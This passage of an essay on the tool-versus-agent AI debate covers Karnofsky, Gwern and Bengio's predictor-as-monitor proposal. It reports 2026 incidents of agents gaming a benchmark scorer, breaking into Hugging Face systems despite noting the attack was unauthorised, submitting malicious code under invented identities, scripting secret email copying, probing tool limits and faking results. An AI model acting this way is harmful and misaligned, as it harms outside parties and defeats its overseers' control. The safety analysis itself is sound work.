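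*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which put the number of agents on the board at about 1,200. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test, and they spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. That effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to get past.

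An AI that only gave advice could have described a weakness in Hugging Face's systems to a security tester, but the tester would have had to decide to attack another company. A person would also have been far slower. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, counts about 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At one minute per action, one person would need about 37 eight-hour working days, so even someone who carried out the plan without questioning it would have given Hugging Face more time to respond.

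Myopia fared badly here. OpenAI found that the unauthorised messages often began when one agent left a note in an outside system as a kind of memory and other agents then discovered it. A model that keeps nothing between runs can therefore gain a memory in any outside system it can write to, as the sceptics would expect.

More importantly for defenders, the same investigation found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the available tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident. If so, the systems in the third column of the table are more dangerous than those in the second, because outcome-based training adds danger that a scaffold alone does not. The most direct way to measure that added danger would be to run a pure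 text predictor through the same test, but nobody has reported doing so.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a cyber-security exercise, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

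Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These differences suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal even when the task is similar. But the runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. All seven models were also working as agents, so the figures can't be used to compare agents with an adviser.

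An AI limited to giving advice could have written the malicious code and the messages, but a person would have had to send them. It could also have tried to persuade its user, which AI can do well, but it could not have contacted the maintainer. Separating advice from action would have stopped this attack before it reached anyone outside the institute. Without that separation, the refusal came from the maintainer, a stranger whom the agent had targeted and who had not agreed to check the institute's experiments. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance kept an attempt from succeeding.

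Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a smaller case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, so no email leaked. Even the worst plan from an adviser likewise does no harm until somebody uses it.

### Incidents without a denominator

We can't calculate a rate of harm from these cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Inc. Russia reports that California's complaint alleges at least 80 incidents at OpenAI alone, and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers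 were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These counts differ so much that they probably measure different things, and none comes with the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble.

OpenAI searched billions of agent runs for misbehaviour. An estimate of less than one incident per ten million runs, from dividing 80 incidents by just one billion runs, would be misleading because the search could miss incidents and many runs may have given the agent little opportunity to do harm. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the company had taken months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical, so the count may keep rising.

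No comparable count exists for advisers either. When someone follows bad advice, others usually treat the result as that person's mistake, and nobody records a security incident. Sycophancy can harm many users without appearing on any of these lists.

The conditions were also unusual. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the models in the Hugging Face case ran with reduced safeguards. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access open. In some of its runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute is unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The cases show what agents can do, but give little idea of how often commercial products do it.

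Still, they help to show where the loss is largest. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI wanted these attacks, so a person using a tool that only gave advice would almost certainly not have carried them out. Less is lost with deliberate crime, because a criminal will follow a tool's instructions, and an agent mainly reduces the time and skill needed. With flattery and manipulation of the user, the loss may be close to zero, since a chat model can do both without taking any other action. The loss is largest when the harm is accidental, and Karnofsky's guarantee that no plan goes ahead unless a person decides on it was meant to prevent such harm.

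### Why tools may lose anyway

The comparison may not matter if nobody keeps using tools. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will replace them for two reasons, one economic and one about learning.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The faster the software gets, the more time is saved, proportionally, by removing the person. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to produce a plan and a reviewer takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the reviewer would double the speed. If the program becomes 100 times faster, removing the reviewer cuts the total from 10.1 minutes to six seconds, which makes the process about 100 times faster.

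People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern's essay, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also argues that customers want results and accept advice only as a substitute, just as someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination.

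Recent practice fits the argument. The software company that He and colleagues studied began to let some changes bypass its human reviewers, and Anthropic made automated checking the default in its coding assistant. But agents have their own costs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing possible incidents and had notified over 100 organisations. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

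A less familiar argument is that a system may learn far more from the same amount of data if it can choose that data itself. Suppose a metal rod bends at some unknown load between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. Finding that load to within a kilogram takes roughly 1,000 tests at random loads, but only ten if each test tries the middle of the range still in doubt, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in recorded human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

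Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent can learn when to stop acting. That seems hard to learn, judging by the Hugging Face agents, which OpenAI found rarely gave up even when a problem seemed impossible.

The two arguments undermine different safety properties. The economic argument is a reason to remove the person, which ends the separation of planning from action. The learning argument is a reason to train on outcomes, which weakens myopia and outcome indifference, but it doesn't require letting the finished system act. AlphaGo, for example, practised on a simulated board, and a person can place its stones. Many of Gwern's examples involve even less agency. One is attention, which ordinary text predictors use without choosing their outputs for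 effects on the world. A developer could accept much of the learning argument and still sell an adviser, though an adviser trained on outcomes would have some incentive to propose Armstrong's seductive plans.

### How the forecast has fared

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He gave no date, so how accurate his prediction looks depends on when someone checks it. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion held after chat models had become popular, one participant credited him with partly foreseeing them but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were already turning such models into agents as fast as they could.

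Another participant noticed that ChatGPT already interpreted most requests with ordinary common sense, which neither forecast had covered. Critics of agents had described a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and goes to disastrous extremes to make sure it is full. A robot built on a model like ChatGPT would probably just fill the cauldron. If agents inherit that common sense from text prediction, replacing tools with them should sacrifice less safety than the early critics feared.

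The incidents of 2026 limit that reassurance. One of the Hugging Face agents noted in its reasoning that its attack was arguably unauthorised, but went ahead with it, so the failure did not come from reading the task too literally. A model can accurately represent what people would object to and still take that action if its training has favoured getting results.

By late 2026, agents that write code, browse and run long tasks were ordinary commercial products. Karnofsky's picture of tool AI described the first few years of general-purpose AI fairly well, but tools did not remain the default, and he had begun to doubt the picture by 2016. Gwern was right about the shift toward agents. Developers first gave models general ability by training them to predict text, then used rewards to train them to act. This order fits a remark in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that reinforcement learning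 is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control it.

This record supports the claim that tools had protections that were given up when agents replaced them, though it is sometimes taken as proof that the safety of tools was an illusion. The economic argument for agents depends on a difference between the two, since removing the person is worthwhile only if the person was slowing the system down, and that limit on speed was one of the protections. This doesn't show that the reviewers caught many problems.

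The right response also depends on which claim is true. If tools never offered any protection, nobody has a reason to keep them. If they did and competition weakened it, then laws, agreements between developers or easier forms of checking might preserve some of it. The few leading developers could agree to hold back agents temporarily while they use tools to work on safety. Such an agreement would be harder to police than a complete halt, because a short loop can turn a tool into an agent.

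### A predictor that checks agents, or becomes one

One compromise keeps the agent but lets a disinterested predictor stop it. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio proposed using non-agentic systems as monitors that reject potentially dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. In a scaffold, the predictor would screen each proposed command before the code ran it, as the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty* screens answers. For the Medicare agent, the code might have the predictor estimate the probability that the next command would open files that the portal's owner had not made public.

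This restores part of the separation between planning and action. The predictor is fast enough to examine every command, which no human reviewer could have done with 17,600 of them. It also fits Gwern's economic argument better than a pure tool does, because a company can add it to an agent without giving up the agent.

But the agent behind the guardrail still chooses its actions for their results, so what happens after a refusal matters a great deal. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. If the agent may carry on after each refusal, about 18 of 17,600 harmful actions get through. If the first refusal ends the run, the guardrail would have to miss 18 in a row for that many to get through, which would be practically impossible if the misses were independent. But one shared flaw could cause all the misses, as with the mental-health chatbot's 10,000 mistakes.

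LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build such a guardrail. In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported on LawZero's formal safety case for the non-agentic version. Canada and Germany have since promised LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars for research and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

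Bengio also makes the bolder claim that an honest predictor could become an agent "that has the same kind of safety guarantees". The predictor first estimates how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and a program can then use these estimates to choose its actions. Bengio made the claim in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, where he also said that his earlier talks had put too much emphasis on systems without agency when the world was demanding agents.

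In the earlier research task, suppose that working from public figures has a 60% chance of fully answering the question and is certain to be safe. Breaking into a portal has a 95% chance of answering it but only a 5% chance of being safe. If the two chances are independent, the break-in achieves both goals with a probability of about 5% (0.95 × 0.05), so the program uses the public figures. Now suppose a third option has a 95% chance of success and a 70% chance of being safe. Its joint probability is about 67%, so a program that maximised that probability would choose this option over the public figures, despite a 30% chance of harm. To prevent this, the program would need a separate limit that rules out dangerous actions before it compares the rest. Bengio's outline does not specify how to balance the two goals.

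Such a program is an agent by any definition used in this debate. It is close to Karnofsky's pseudocode, except that it executes the chosen action instead of reporting it. The predictor inside it could remain indifferent to outcomes, but the program would search for the action with the best estimate, and such a search tends to find cases where the estimates are wrong. Bengio told Wiblin that modifying the predictor's training could provide the guarantees.

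He also said in April that he had not yet released the mathematics, and the theory paper he promised was about the non-agentic version. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty* also does not cover agents built from the predictor, so it does not directly support the claim about agents. That claim would need a proof that the predictor's estimates remain reliable when a program searches for the action that scores best on them.
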